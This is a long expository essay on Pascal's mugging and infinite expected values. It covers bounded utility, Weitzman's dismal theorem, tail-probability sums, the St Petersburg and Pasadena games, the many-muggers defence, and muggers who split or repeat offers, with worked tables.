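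Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claims that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate this conclusion. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that the proof can be repaired by comparing the game with an arbitrarily large certain payment. We can check Varma's point with a finite version of the game. Suppose Menger's game stops after 20 tosses and pays 1 coin, worth ln 1 = 0 utils, if every toss lands tails. The expected utility is 20 × ½ = 10 utils, the same as a certain payment of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 coins. A player with logarithmic utility would therefore turn down 20,000 coins to play, even though he would win less than 3,000 coins 15 times out of 16. Allowing more tosses raises the equivalent payment without limit.

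Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, state the general result that expected utility is finite for every possible distribution of outcomes if and only if utility is bounded. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* describes the resulting choice between bounding utility and ruling out some gambles.

A victim with unbounded utility can still keep his wallet. No single offer has an expected value above the price c if p(N) is at most c/u(N) for every N. But this bound depends on what he cares about, and his credences should depend on his evidence about the mugger. If he comes to care more about large payoffs, his old credences may exceed the new bound, even though he has learned nothing new about whether the mugger is honest.

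### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists face the same problem with catastrophes, which involve a small chance of an enormous loss instead of an enormous gain. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers how much people today should give up to guarantee people about two centuries from now one extra unit of consumption. The answer depends on expected *marginal utility*, the value of one more unit of consumption, averaged over how rich or poor the future might be.

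Weitzman assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a standard family of utility functions in which the value of an extra unit of consumption rises by the same factor each time consumption halves. He suggests a risk aversion of 2, which makes marginal utility 1/C², where C is future consumption as a fraction of today's. If consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much, and this value grows without limit as C approaches zero.

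He also assumes that people don't know how uncertain the future is. In his main example, ln C follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean and an unknown spread, s. People estimate s from n observations, starting from a prior proportional to s⁻ᵏ, which favours no particular scale. Averaging over bell curves of every possible width then gives them a Student-t distribution. This resembles a bell curve in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

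If C = e⁻ˣ, a larger x means a poorer future. In the far tail, the probability density falls like x to the power −(n + k), while marginal utility grows like e²ˣ. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product rises without limit and expected marginal utility is infinite. More observations make n larger, so the product starts rising at a larger x, but no finite number of observations makes the expectation finite. If people knew s, the density would fall roughly like e to the power −x²/2s², which is fast enough to keep expected marginal utility finite.

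The table takes n + k = 10 and leaves out constant factors.

| x | Consumption as a fraction of today's | Density, x⁻¹⁰ | Marginal utility, e²ˣ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 10⁻⁷ | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 |

The product falls until x = 5 and then rises. The infinity therefore comes entirely from futures in which people consume less than 1% of what they do now, and mostly from futures far poorer than that.

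The theorem concerns the price of a sure unit of future consumption, not expected loss directly. But with a risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, or −eˣ. Its magnitude grows exponentially in x while the density falls only as a power of x, so the expected loss is also infinite.

In his formal statement, Weitzman keeps expected marginal utility finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, which he links to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If it values its survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, D is about 0.01, and at 1,000 times, D is about 0.001. Expected marginal utility still grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows. He credits the underlying example to Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), which found that small changes in the assumed distribution, or in what people already know, can determine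 whether expected utility under CRRA exists.

### Putting a cap on marginal utility

The economist William Nordhaus argues in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under "limited conditions" on uncertainty and preferences, and he finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate. He had earlier objected that CRRA utility can produce extreme results. Weitzman answers in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility in all his own models, so the objection counts against them too.

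Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects that the utility function lets marginal utility grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. An extra unit of consumption should be worth a great deal to people who have almost nothing, but not an infinite amount. He compares two distributions for the rise in temperature, T, in degrees Celsius. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 degrees, but the chance of at least 20 degrees is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed exponential distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), so with a risk aversion of 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². Its expected value is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

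If marginal utility stops rising at 10 degrees, when people have lost about 90% of their consumption, Pindyck's formulas give 12.6 for the thin tail and 12.8 for the fat one, so the choice of distribution hardly matters. If it stops at 9 degrees, the thin tail gives the higher figure, 12.5 against 11.9.

But under the fat tail, the expected value depends heavily on the cap. It is 63 if marginal utility keeps rising until consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level (Weitzman's first value of D), and 298 if it keeps rising until consumption falls to a thousandth (his second). The thin tail gives about 13 in both cases. This supports Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity leaves a number that may be very large and depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. He says the same about priors that make the answer finite by strongly ruling out large values of s.

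Ikefuji and colleagues work out which utility functions are compatible with which tails. CRRA utility works if ln C is normally distributed but fails if it follows a Student-t distribution, however many degrees of freedom that has. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the expected price of a sure future unit is finite for every distribution exactly when marginal utility stays finite as consumption goes to zero, a condition Pindyck proposed. Two functions meet this condition. One is exponential utility, 1 − e⁻ᵝˣ, where x is now consumption per person and β is a positive constant. The other is "Pareto utility", which behaves much like CRRA at ordinary consumption levels but levels off near zero.

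They then put Pareto utility into a climate model and replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t. The probability that half the world's population would fall into extreme poverty rose by a factor of 43,000, but the optimal cut in current emissions stayed at 9.1%. They conclude, contrary to Weitzman, that policy need not be very sensitive to the tail.

Much of this result comes from their choice of utility function. Under Pareto utility with their constants, an extra unit of consumption is worth only about 56 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. Under exponential utility, the ratio is about 7. With Weitzman's D of 0.01, it can be 10,000.

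## Adding up every possible payoff, whether one pays or refuses

So far each offer has had only two possible results, in which the mugger delivers either N or nothing. But a mugger who promises 1,000 happy days might deliver only 900, or he might be moved by the victim's trust and deliver a million. The full expected value of paying is a sum over every payoff that could follow. Refusing also has an expected value, because the mugger might reward people who keep their wallets. From here on, N is again a number of utils.

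### Promises and payoffs

The credence p(N) is conditional on the mugger having promised exactly N. Let r(N) be the victim's credence that he will receive exactly N if he pays, whatever the mugger promised. The *tail probability*, T(N), is his credence that he will receive N or more if he pays. If payoffs come in whole utils, T(N) = r(N) + r(N + 1) + r(N + 2) + ...

The victim will end up with exactly one payoff, so the values of r(N), starting with r(0), must add up to 1. T(N) therefore starts at 1, never rises, and goes to zero as N grows. These constraints don't apply to p(N), because each of its values assumes that the mugger has made a different promise. A very trusting victim could give every promise a credence of 0.9 without contradicting himself, even though these credences add up to infinity. Similarly, someone can consistently think that each of twenty friends is 90% reliable.

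Values of p(N) can add up to any positive number or to infinity, and values of r(N) for payoffs above zero can add up to any number up to 1. The claim in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that infinitely many credences must add up to 1 or infinity is therefore false for both kinds. The essay also correctly notes that nobody can pick a whole number at random with an equal chance for each. This means that r(N) cannot have a floor above zero, since its values would then add up to infinity, but p(N) can have one because its values are allowed to do so.

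If the mugger always delivers either what he promised or nothing, r(N) is p(N) multiplied by the chance that he promises N. Before the victim hears the promise, the expected value of paying is a weighted average of N × p(N) over the possible promises, so it can't exceed the ceiling on N × p(N). A ceiling on single offers is therefore enough to bound the expected value when each promise has only one possible reward, but it may not be enough when one payment could bring any of infinitely many rewards.

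### The St Petersburg game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a modern version of the game that pays in utils, with a prize of 2ᵏ utils if the first head comes on toss k. The chance of this is 2⁻ᵏ, so each prize adds

2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 util

to the expected value. Someone who maximises expected value would pay no more than 1 util for a ticket to any one of these prizes. But the game includes all of them, and 1 + 1 + 1 + ... eventually exceeds any price.

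The player has a three-in-four chance of winning at most 4 utils. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) estimates that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play if the payoffs were in dollars. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover nevertheless argue, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that the game is worth any finite price. A version that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if they all land tails, is worth n utils. The full game must be worth at least as much as every such version, and n can be as large as we like.

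Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank can pay no more than 2³⁰ utils, or about a billion, the game is worth only 31 utils. Each of the first 30 tosses adds 1 util, and the chance that they all land tails, in which case the player takes everything in the bank, adds 1 more.

But the player can't be certain that the bank has a limit. Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any credence above zero in the full game makes the expected value infinite again. Suppose the mugger offers to play it with Pascal, whose credence that the mugger can and will pay whatever prize comes up is 10⁻¹⁶. Each prize then adds 10⁻¹⁶ utils to the expected value. The first 10¹⁶ prizes together add 1 util, which is what the wallet is worth to Pascal, and the total keeps growing without limit because there are infinitely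 many prizes.

### Expected value as a sum of tail probabilities

Tail probabilities make it easier to see when such a total is finite. A payoff of 3 utils is also a payoff of at least 2 and of at least 1, so its probability counts towards T(1), T(2) and T(3). In general, the probability of receiving exactly N counts towards N different tail probabilities, and adds N × r(N) to their total. So when payoffs are whole numbers,

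expected value = T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ...

For example, suppose someone has a ½ chance of nothing, a ¼ chance of 1 util and a ¼ chance of 3 utils. The usual sum is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1. The tail probabilities, the chances of getting at least 1, 2 and 3 utils, are ½, ¼ and ¼, which also add up to 1.

In the St Petersburg game, T(N) always lies between 1/N and 2/N. Suppose, more generally, that a proportional penalty applies to the tail, so that T(N) = a/N. The expected value is then

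a × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ...).

The terms ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½. So do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit, however small a is.

If T(N), the victim's credence in a payoff of at least N utils, is a/N, then his expected value is unbounded, but he would miss this if he looked only at his credences in exact payoffs. His credence in a payoff of exactly N, r(N), is a/N − a/(N + 1), or a/(N(N + 1)), which falls roughly as 1/N². A payoff of exactly a million utils therefore adds only about a/1,000,000 to the expected value. But the million or so possible payoffs between one million and two million utils together add about 0.7a. The payoffs between two and four million add about the same amount, as does each further doubling.

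If there is a largest possible payoff, M, the total is finite. When payoffs need not be whole numbers, the expected value is the area under T instead of a sum. Let T equal a for payoffs up to 1 util, then a/N up to M, and zero beyond. The area is

a + a ln M = a(1 + ln M).

If M is 10¹⁶, the total is about 38a. With a = 0.1, N × T(N) is never more than 0.1 utils, but paying is worth about 3.8 utils, so the victim gives up his wallet. If M is a googolplex, the total is about 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ × a, so he would give it up even if a were one in a billion.

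The total is finite without any cap if T falls a little faster. Let T equal 1 up to 1 util and N⁻ˢ from there on. For any s above 1, the area is

1 + 1/(s − 1) = s/(s − 1).

The expected value is 2 utils when s is 2, but 101 utils when s is 1.01. The table shows how much of the total remains if no payoff can exceed M.

| Largest payoff M | T = 1/N | T = 1/N^1.01 | T = 1/N^1.1 | T = 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
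| 10⁶ | 14.8 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 10¹⁶ | 37.8 | 31.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 231 | 91 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | infinite | 101 | 11 | 2 |

If one person's credence in receiving N utils or more is 1/N and another's is 1/N^1.01, they hardly disagree about anything they could check. For 10¹⁶ utils or more, the first person's credence is 10⁻¹⁶ and the second's is about 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Yet the gamble has infinite expected value for the first person and an expected value of 101 utils for the second, 10 of which come from payoffs greater than 10¹⁰⁰. It is hard to imagine evidence about strangers and their promises that would favour one exponent over the other.

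### Why there is no slowest sufficient rate

A victim might look for the slowest fall in T that keeps his expected value finite, so that he could be as trusting as possible without risk of an infinite total. There is no such rate. An exponent of exactly 1 is too small and every exponent above 1 is large enough, but some rules fall faster than 1/N and slower than all of those powers. For example, take

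T(N) = 1/(N (ln N)ˢ)

for N above e, or about 2.7. If we write u for ln N, the area under this curve becomes the area under 1/uˢ from u = 1 onwards, which again is finite only if s is above 1. If s is 2, the area is 1. If s is 1, the area up to M is ln ln M, which is 3.6 when M is 10¹⁶, 5.4 when M is 10¹⁰⁰ and 231 when M is a googolplex. It grows extremely slowly, but it has no limit. In that case N × T(N) is 1/ln N, which goes to zero, so a tail can fall faster than proportionally and still have an infinite total.

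The rule 1/(N ln N (ln ln N)ˢ) also gives a finite total only if s is above 1, and the same condition holds however many more logarithms we add in this way.

In fact, any sufficient rule has a slower one that is also sufficient. Suppose that T(N) never reaches zero but has a finite sum, and let R(N) be the part of the sum from T(N) onwards. Now consider T(N)/√R(N). Since R(N) goes to zero, these new credences become larger and larger relative to the old ones. To see that their sum is still finite, note that T(N) is R(N) − R(N + 1). Factorising this as a difference of two squares gives

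T(N)/√R(N) ≤ 2(√R(N) − √R(N + 1)).

When we add up the right-hand side over every N, every square root after the first cancels, leaving 2√R(1). If the new values ever rise with N or exceed 1, they can't be tail probabilities, but we can fix this by replacing each one with the lowest value so far and dividing them all by a constant. Applied to 1/N², this method gives a rule that falls roughly like 1/N^1.5. Repeating the method gives rules that fall roughly like 1/N^1.25, then 1/N^1.125, getting closer to 1/N without reaching it.

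So the requirement that expected value be finite can't tell the victim how trusting to be.

### What refusing might bring

A victim who refuses to pay still has some tiny chance of an enormous payoff, so he should compare paying with refusing. Let d(N) be his credence that he will receive N utils if he pays, minus his credence that he will receive N utils if he refuses. The possibility of receiving N utils then contributes N × d(N) utils to the expected value of paying minus that of refusing.

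Suppose N is 10³⁰ and both credences are about 10⁻²⁰. This one payoff contributes about 10 billion utils to the value of each choice. If the credences are exactly equal, the two contributions cancel and the victim keeps his wallet. But if the credence for paying is higher by one part in a million, the difference is 10⁻²⁶, and it is worth

10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁶ = 10,000 utils.

To keep a wallet worth 1 util, he needs the two credences to agree to within one part in 10 billion.

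So the difference between the credences, d(N), has to shrink as N grows. The credences themselves can fall too slowly to keep expected value bounded on their own, as long as N × d(N), added up over all payoffs, comes to no more than the price. But the cancellation then has to become more and more exact as N grows. If the chance of a reward for refusing always offsets all but a millionth of the chance of a reward for paying, this has the same effect as multiplying p(N) by a millionth. Under the square-root rule, p(N) = 10⁻⁶/√N, the mugger could get the wallet by promising more than 10¹² utils. Now he has to promise more than 10²⁴, which is no harder for him.

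Yudkowsky doubted that the expected payoffs would cancel exactly. He thought that the many possible gods provided an easy answer to Pascal's original wager, since all infinite rewards are the same size and it is easy to argue that they cancel. With finite stakes, whether they cancel has to be calculated. He imagined an artificial intelligence that calculated its credences instead of dismissing the mugger. Unless the expected payoffs cancelled exactly, he argued, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine what it did.

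Commenters on his post disagreed about whether there is any difference between paying and refusing. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely and not less. Typing QWERTYUIOP might also, for all we know, cause vast suffering outside our simulation, but nobody avoids typing it. Another answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. A third replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him, and that if this claim is false, he has told an outrageous lie to get money.

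The last reply is a good reason to give the mugger's word very little weight, but it doesn't show that his word has no weight. In the example above, even a difference of one part in a million was worth 10,000 wallets.

### The many-muggers defence

Hiller and Hasan think the cancellation does work. Late in their dialogue, as Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger asks about the mugger's friends, who have gathered in the alley. If Pascal declines an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, one of the friends might give him the same reward *because* he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal reminds him that he has insisted throughout the conversation that nothing possible should have a credence of zero.

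Hiller and Hasan call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" once someone has included it in their calculation. In their view, the mugger tricks Pascal into including the remote rewards for paying while leaving out equally remote rewards for refusing. They call their answer the "many muggers" response, after the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager.

Pascal first argues that every story that overturns the laws of nature is about as unlikely as every other, because credence reaches some lower limit. The stranger rejects this because some of these stories combine others, and so must be less likely than their parts. He proposes instead that each unlikely outcome of paying can be matched with an unlikely outcome of refusing that has the same probability and reward. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, but as far as anyone can tell,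 it is just as likely to fly into Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it. Pascal can therefore leave both sets of outcomes out of his calculation.

This is different from ignoring small probabilities in general. Pascal agrees that he should count the slight risk that driving his car will make the climate worse, because the drive is more likely to do harm than good. The mugger then points out that any large risk can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and each possibility is extremely unlikely. Pascal takes several steps back, because each is less likely if he moves away, so they don't cancel out when he compares staying with moving.

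Whether an equal expected payoff from refusing offsets the mugger's promise depends on how much evidence his word provides. The mugger protests that he is standing there and has given his word, while the generous friends are speculation. The stranger answers that a being with almost unlimited powers probably wouldn't bother to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such powers.

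That seems right, but it only lowers Pascal's credence that he is dealing with a magician. He needs to know whether a magician would be more likely to reward him for paying than for refusing. Suppose the stranger's argument divides both credences in the earlier example by a thousand, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²³. If they still differ by one part in a million, a promise of 10³⁰ utils favours paying by 10 utils, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

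Hiller and Hasan's better argument is based on Pascal's ignorance. Some of the strange possibilities may be more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to expect more from those that reward paying than from those that reward refusing. A person's credences already reflect what they don't know, so Pascal doesn't need to believe that the universe is perfectly balanced. If he thinks the true difference is equally likely to be 10,000 utils in favour of paying or 10,000 utils in favour of refusing, the expected difference is zero.

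But he does need to be almost perfectly undecided. If he thinks there is a 50.01% chance that the difference favours paying and a 49.99% chance that it favours refusing, the expected difference is

0.5001 × 10,000 − 0.4999 × 10,000 = 2 utils,

and he should pay. So the defence works only if Pascal takes a magician's statement "I will reward you if you pay" as practically no evidence about which choice the magician will reward. I would expect most people to lean at least slightly towards the choice he named, even if they can't guess at his motives. The stranger himself concedes that if the totals for the two sets are not equal, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

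### Pairing infinitely many payoffs

If there are infinitely many possible rewards on each side, even perfect partners raise a problem, because the sum of an infinite series can depend on the order of its terms. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, illustrate this with the Pasadena game. A player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss k, he wins 2ᵏ/k utils when k is odd and loses 2ᵏ/k utils when k is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

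1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − ...,

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each win:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + ...

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the win before it leaves ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + ..., and each term is half the corresponding term of the original series. The total is therefore also half, about 0.35, even though every win and loss still appears exactly once.

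Adding the terms in a different order can give a different total. The wins alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach a total of 100, we can add wins until the total passes 100, then subtract one loss, then add wins until it passes 100 again, and so on. Since the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 100. Nover and Hájek imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in whatever order. This doesn't change the game, so it is hard to see why it should change the game's value.

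The many-muggers defence can have the same problem. Suppose that for each k there is one possible magician who gives 2ᵏ utils to people who pay, and another who gives 2ᵏ utils to people who refuse. Pascal's credence in each of them is 10⁻⁹ × 2⁻ᵏ, so each adds a billionth of a util to the expected value of paying or refusing. If Pascal pairs each magician with the one who offers the same amount for the opposite choice, every pair cancels and the total difference is zero. But he could also set aside the first two billion magicians who reward payment, then pair the next one with the first who rewards refusal, the one after that with the second, and so on. Every pair still cancels and every magician is still counted, but the two billion he set aside favour paying by 2 utils.

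Hiller and Hasan can rule this out, because they pair possibilities only when both the probability and the reward are the same. The second pairing matches a reward of 2 utils with a vastly larger one that is correspondingly less likely. If Pascal follows their rule, paying and refusing give him the same chance of every payoff, whatever order he lists them in. The only difference is that paying costs him his wallet, so he should refuse.

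This is a convincing reason to keep the wallet, and it relies on the principle that two choices with the same chances of the same payoffs are equally good. Pascal can't calculate the difference in expected value, because both totals are infinite and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Hiller and Hasan correctly present their defence as consistent with classical decision theory, but it also needs this further principle when the totals are infinite.

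Even if the possible payoffs from paying and refusing balance exactly overall, they may not balance once the mugger has named a number. John Norton's *Exchange paradox* concerns two players who receive envelopes with different amounts of money. For any given amount, both players have the same chance of receiving it, but whatever amount a player finds, he can expect to gain by swapping. Suppose the envelopes hold 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ coins with probability ⅓ × (⅔)ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a player finds 8 coins, the other envelope holds 16 coins with probability 2/5 and 4 coins with probability 3/5. That averages 8.8 coins, so he wants to swap. The other player also wants to swap, whatever he has found.

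Norton argues that these separate expectations give no grounds for swapping, because the decision has to rest on their sum, which doesn't converge. Similarly, Pascal could regard paying and refusing as evenly matched before the mugger speaks, yet find that paying is better given any particular promise he might hear. Norton's answer is therefore more useful to a player who has to decide before opening his envelope than to someone who has just heard a promise of 10³⁰ utils.

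### Comparing infinite and undefined totals

The expected value of a mixture of gains and losses is usually found by calculating the expected gain and the expected loss separately, then subtracting. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) gives the standard rule that the result is undefined if both are infinite. Its example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical curve with very fat tails. For large N, the chance of gaining N or more is about 0.32/N, and the chance of losing N or more is the same. A victim has credences like this if he thinks the mugger is as likely to be a demon as a benefactor and applies a proportional penalty to both possibilities. His expected value for paying is therefore undefined, rather than zero or infinite.

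In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind for the value of humanity's whole future. If so, someone who cares impartially about everyone, adds up the value of their lives and goes by expected value alone can never call one real option better than another. In the mugging, expected value would then give Pascal no reason either to hand over his wallet or to keep it.

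One way to compare choices that both have infinite expected value is to take the difference between their payoffs in each case before adding anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd game", which always pays 1 util more than the St Petersburg game. Both games have infinite expected value, but Petrograd pays 1 util more however the coin lands, so the expected *difference* is 1. This helps a victim who thinks that some magician might run a St Petersburg game for him tomorrow whether he pays today or not. The possible prizes are the same either way, so the only difference is whether he keeps his wallet.

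It doesn't help if the magician who rewards payment and the magician who rewards refusal are different people. In an example from Martin Peterson, one game offers a ¼ chance of a free St Petersburg game as a bonus, and another offers a ⅛ chance. The first is obviously better, but the two bonuses come on different tosses, so the case-by-case differences include both plus and minus infinity and have no sum. In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) finds that proposals for extending expected utility theory often give no answer even when the right ranking seems obvious.

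Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, tries to give infinite totals exact sizes using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. He values an infinite sum by how its running total grows. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the value of this sum ω. The value of 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is then 2ω. A 50% chance of a gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself, even when the gamble's value is infinite. Ord argues that bounding utility to avoid infinite totals is premature, since it also changes how we rank finite options.

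The order of the terms still matters. If Ord adds up the St Petersburg game toss by toss, its value is ω, but if he goes through the possible payoffs in order of size, it is only about log₂ ω, because most whole numbers are not prizes. The first million tosses contribute a million utils, while the payoffs up to a million utils contribute only 19. Ord prefers the second method, which always gives the same value to two gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs.

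Ord's method also shows how much an inexact cancellation can matter. Suppose the tail probability is a/N if Pascal refuses and one part in a million higher if he pays. Ord assigns the value log ω to the area under 1/N from 1 onwards. Paying is therefore better by about 10⁻⁶ × a × log ω, which is infinite, so Pascal should give up anything finite that he owns. If the largest possible payoff is M, the difference is 10⁻⁶ × a(1 + ln M). With a = 0.1 and M = 10¹⁶, that is about four millionths of a util, so Pascal should keep his wallet. The difference doesn't reach 1 util until M has more than four million digits.

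## Splitting, repeating and multiplying the offer

A mugger can make more than one offer. He can ask for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, come back tomorrow, or bring friends who make their own promises. A ceiling limits what each offer can be worth, but a victim who accepts enough offers below it can still lose everything.

### One large offer or many small ones

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that credence should fall exactly in proportion to the promise, because the mugger can divide his offer. If credence falls more slowly, he wins by raising the offer, and if it falls faster, he wins by dividing it. He asks for a penny, promises a correspondingly small reward, and says he will repeat the request 1,999 times. The victim believes a small promise much more readily than a large one, so he may accept all 2,000 requests even though he would refuse a single request for $20 with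 the same total reward. Under a proportional penalty, the essay claims, the total expected value is the same however the mugger divides the offer, so the victim accepts both versions or refuses both.

This last step is wrong. Under the rule p(N) = a/N, every piece is worth a, so k pieces are worth k × a. Suppose a is $1 and the mugger promises $20,000 in return for $20. The victim's credence is 1 in 20,000, so the offer is worth $1 to him and he refuses. Now suppose the mugger instead makes 2,000 promises, each of $10 in return for a penny. The victim's credence in each promise is 1 in 10, so each is worth $1 to him, and he accepts them all. He pays $20 in total for promises he values at $2,000. The same reversal happens for any a between a penny and $20.

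The table compares four rules that all give a promise of 10¹² utils a credence of 10⁻¹², so its expected value is 1 util. The last column shows what happens when the mugger splits the promise into a million promises of a million utils each.

| Rule | Credence in a promise of 10⁶ | Value of one promise of 10¹² | Value of a million promises of 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² for every promise | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 1 |
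| 10⁻⁶/√N | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/N | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹²/N² (for N of at least 10⁶) | 1 | 1 | 10¹² |

Dividing the offer helps the mugger more when credence falls faster, as the essay says. But it also helps him under the proportional and square-root rules. Only the constant credence is unaffected, and we can show that this is true in general. If the mugger divides both the promise N and the price c by k, the victim accepts each piece if

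(N/k) × p(N/k) > c/k, which is the same as N × p(N/k) > c.

If p(N/k) is higher than p(N), the mugger can set a total price between N × p(N) and N × p(N/k), and the victim will refuse the whole offer but accept it split into k equal pieces. His decision is independent of k at every price only if p(N/k) = p(N), so his credence must be the same for every promise, as it was when Pascal lost his wallet in Bostrom's story.

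The essay may have reached its conclusion by shrinking the reward while keeping the price fixed, a test that a proportional penalty does pass. The claim is also true if credence depends on the rate of return, N/c. That would fit the essay's statement that a victim with a constant of 0.9 refuses every mugging and one with a constant of 1.1 accepts every mugging. Suppose the victim's credence is b × c/N, where b is a plain number. The offer is then worth b × c, so he accepts if b is greater than 1. Dividing the offer leaves N/c unchanged, so it doesn't affect his decision.

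This rule has some appeal because people do distrust high returns, but it means that the victim finds a promise of $1,000 a hundred times more believable when the mugger asks for $10 than when he asks for 10 cents. The rule also doesn't limit how much the mugger can ask for. If b is 1.1, he can ask for everything the victim owns in a single offer, as long as he promises enough in return.

### The smallest promise

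If credence depends only on the size of each promise, no rate of fall protects the victim from a mugger who splits a large offer into many small ones. Suppose the victim gives a promise of 1 util a credence of one in a thousand. The promise has an expected value of 0.001 utils, so he accepts it at a price of 0.0009 utils. If the mugger repeats the offer, after 1,112 payments he has taken more than a wallet worth 1 util. The victim's credence in larger promises doesn't matter, because the mugger never makes one.

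*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers lowering all the credences until the victim refuses small deals too. Someone who gives a 2% credence to a promise of a dollar will pay a penny for it, so we could lower that credence below 1%. According to the essay, the mugger can then ask for a fraction of a penny in return for the same fraction of a dollar. This works only if the victim's credence rises above 1% as the promises shrink. If it levels off at 0.9%, he refuses every offer that pays 100 to 1, however small, but the mugger can offer 200 to 1 instead.

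The victim also cannot escape by ignoring small credences. Suppose his credence in a promise of N utils is 1/N, and he treats any credence below one in a million as zero. He then gives nothing for a promise of a billion utils, but he values a thousand promises of a million utils at 1 util each. The essay also describes a more direct way to exploit such a cutoff. Someone who treats a 1 in 20 chance as zero agrees to roll a 20-sided die, winning a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and paying an enormous sum on a 20, because he considers each roll free money. If the sum is $1,000, he loses nearly $50 per roll on average and has a 64% chance of rolling at least one 20 in his first 20 rolls.

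### How much repeated offers can take

The value of money does set some limit on the victim's losses, because each dollar matters more to someone with fewer left. Suppose the victim has $10,000, his utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth, and the mugger promises utils under a proportional penalty with a = 0.001. For a single offer, the victim will pay just under $10. If the mugger asks for $1 at a time, the victim keeps paying until he has about $1,000 left, when losing another dollar lowers his utility by a thousandth of a util. If the mugger asks for a penny at a time, the victim keeps paying until he has about $10 left.

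In the last case he makes about 999,000 payments. He gives up 6.9 utils and values the promises he collects at 999 utils, so by his own credences he has done extremely well. Russell (2022) jokes about this in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximise expected utility, and that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal calls this good news, since every mugging brings him another expected surplus.

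A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if each $10 payment has a one in a quadrillion chance of winning, someone with all the money in the world is still 94.08% likely to run out before he wins. The figure implies a fortune of about $610 trillion. Even that many payments are too few for the law of large numbers to make a win likely. Pascal will still keep paying if the prize is worth more than 10¹⁶ dollars to him, because each payment then has an expected value above $10.

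Russell's Pascal tries to protect himself by deciding in advance how to treat future muggers, but finds that this changes nothing. However a mugger might look, Pascal already has a credence that someone who looks like that is honest. If the offer is good by that credence, the best plan is to accept it. Arnauld then asks whether Pascal can estimate such tiny probabilities correctly when a mugger appears.

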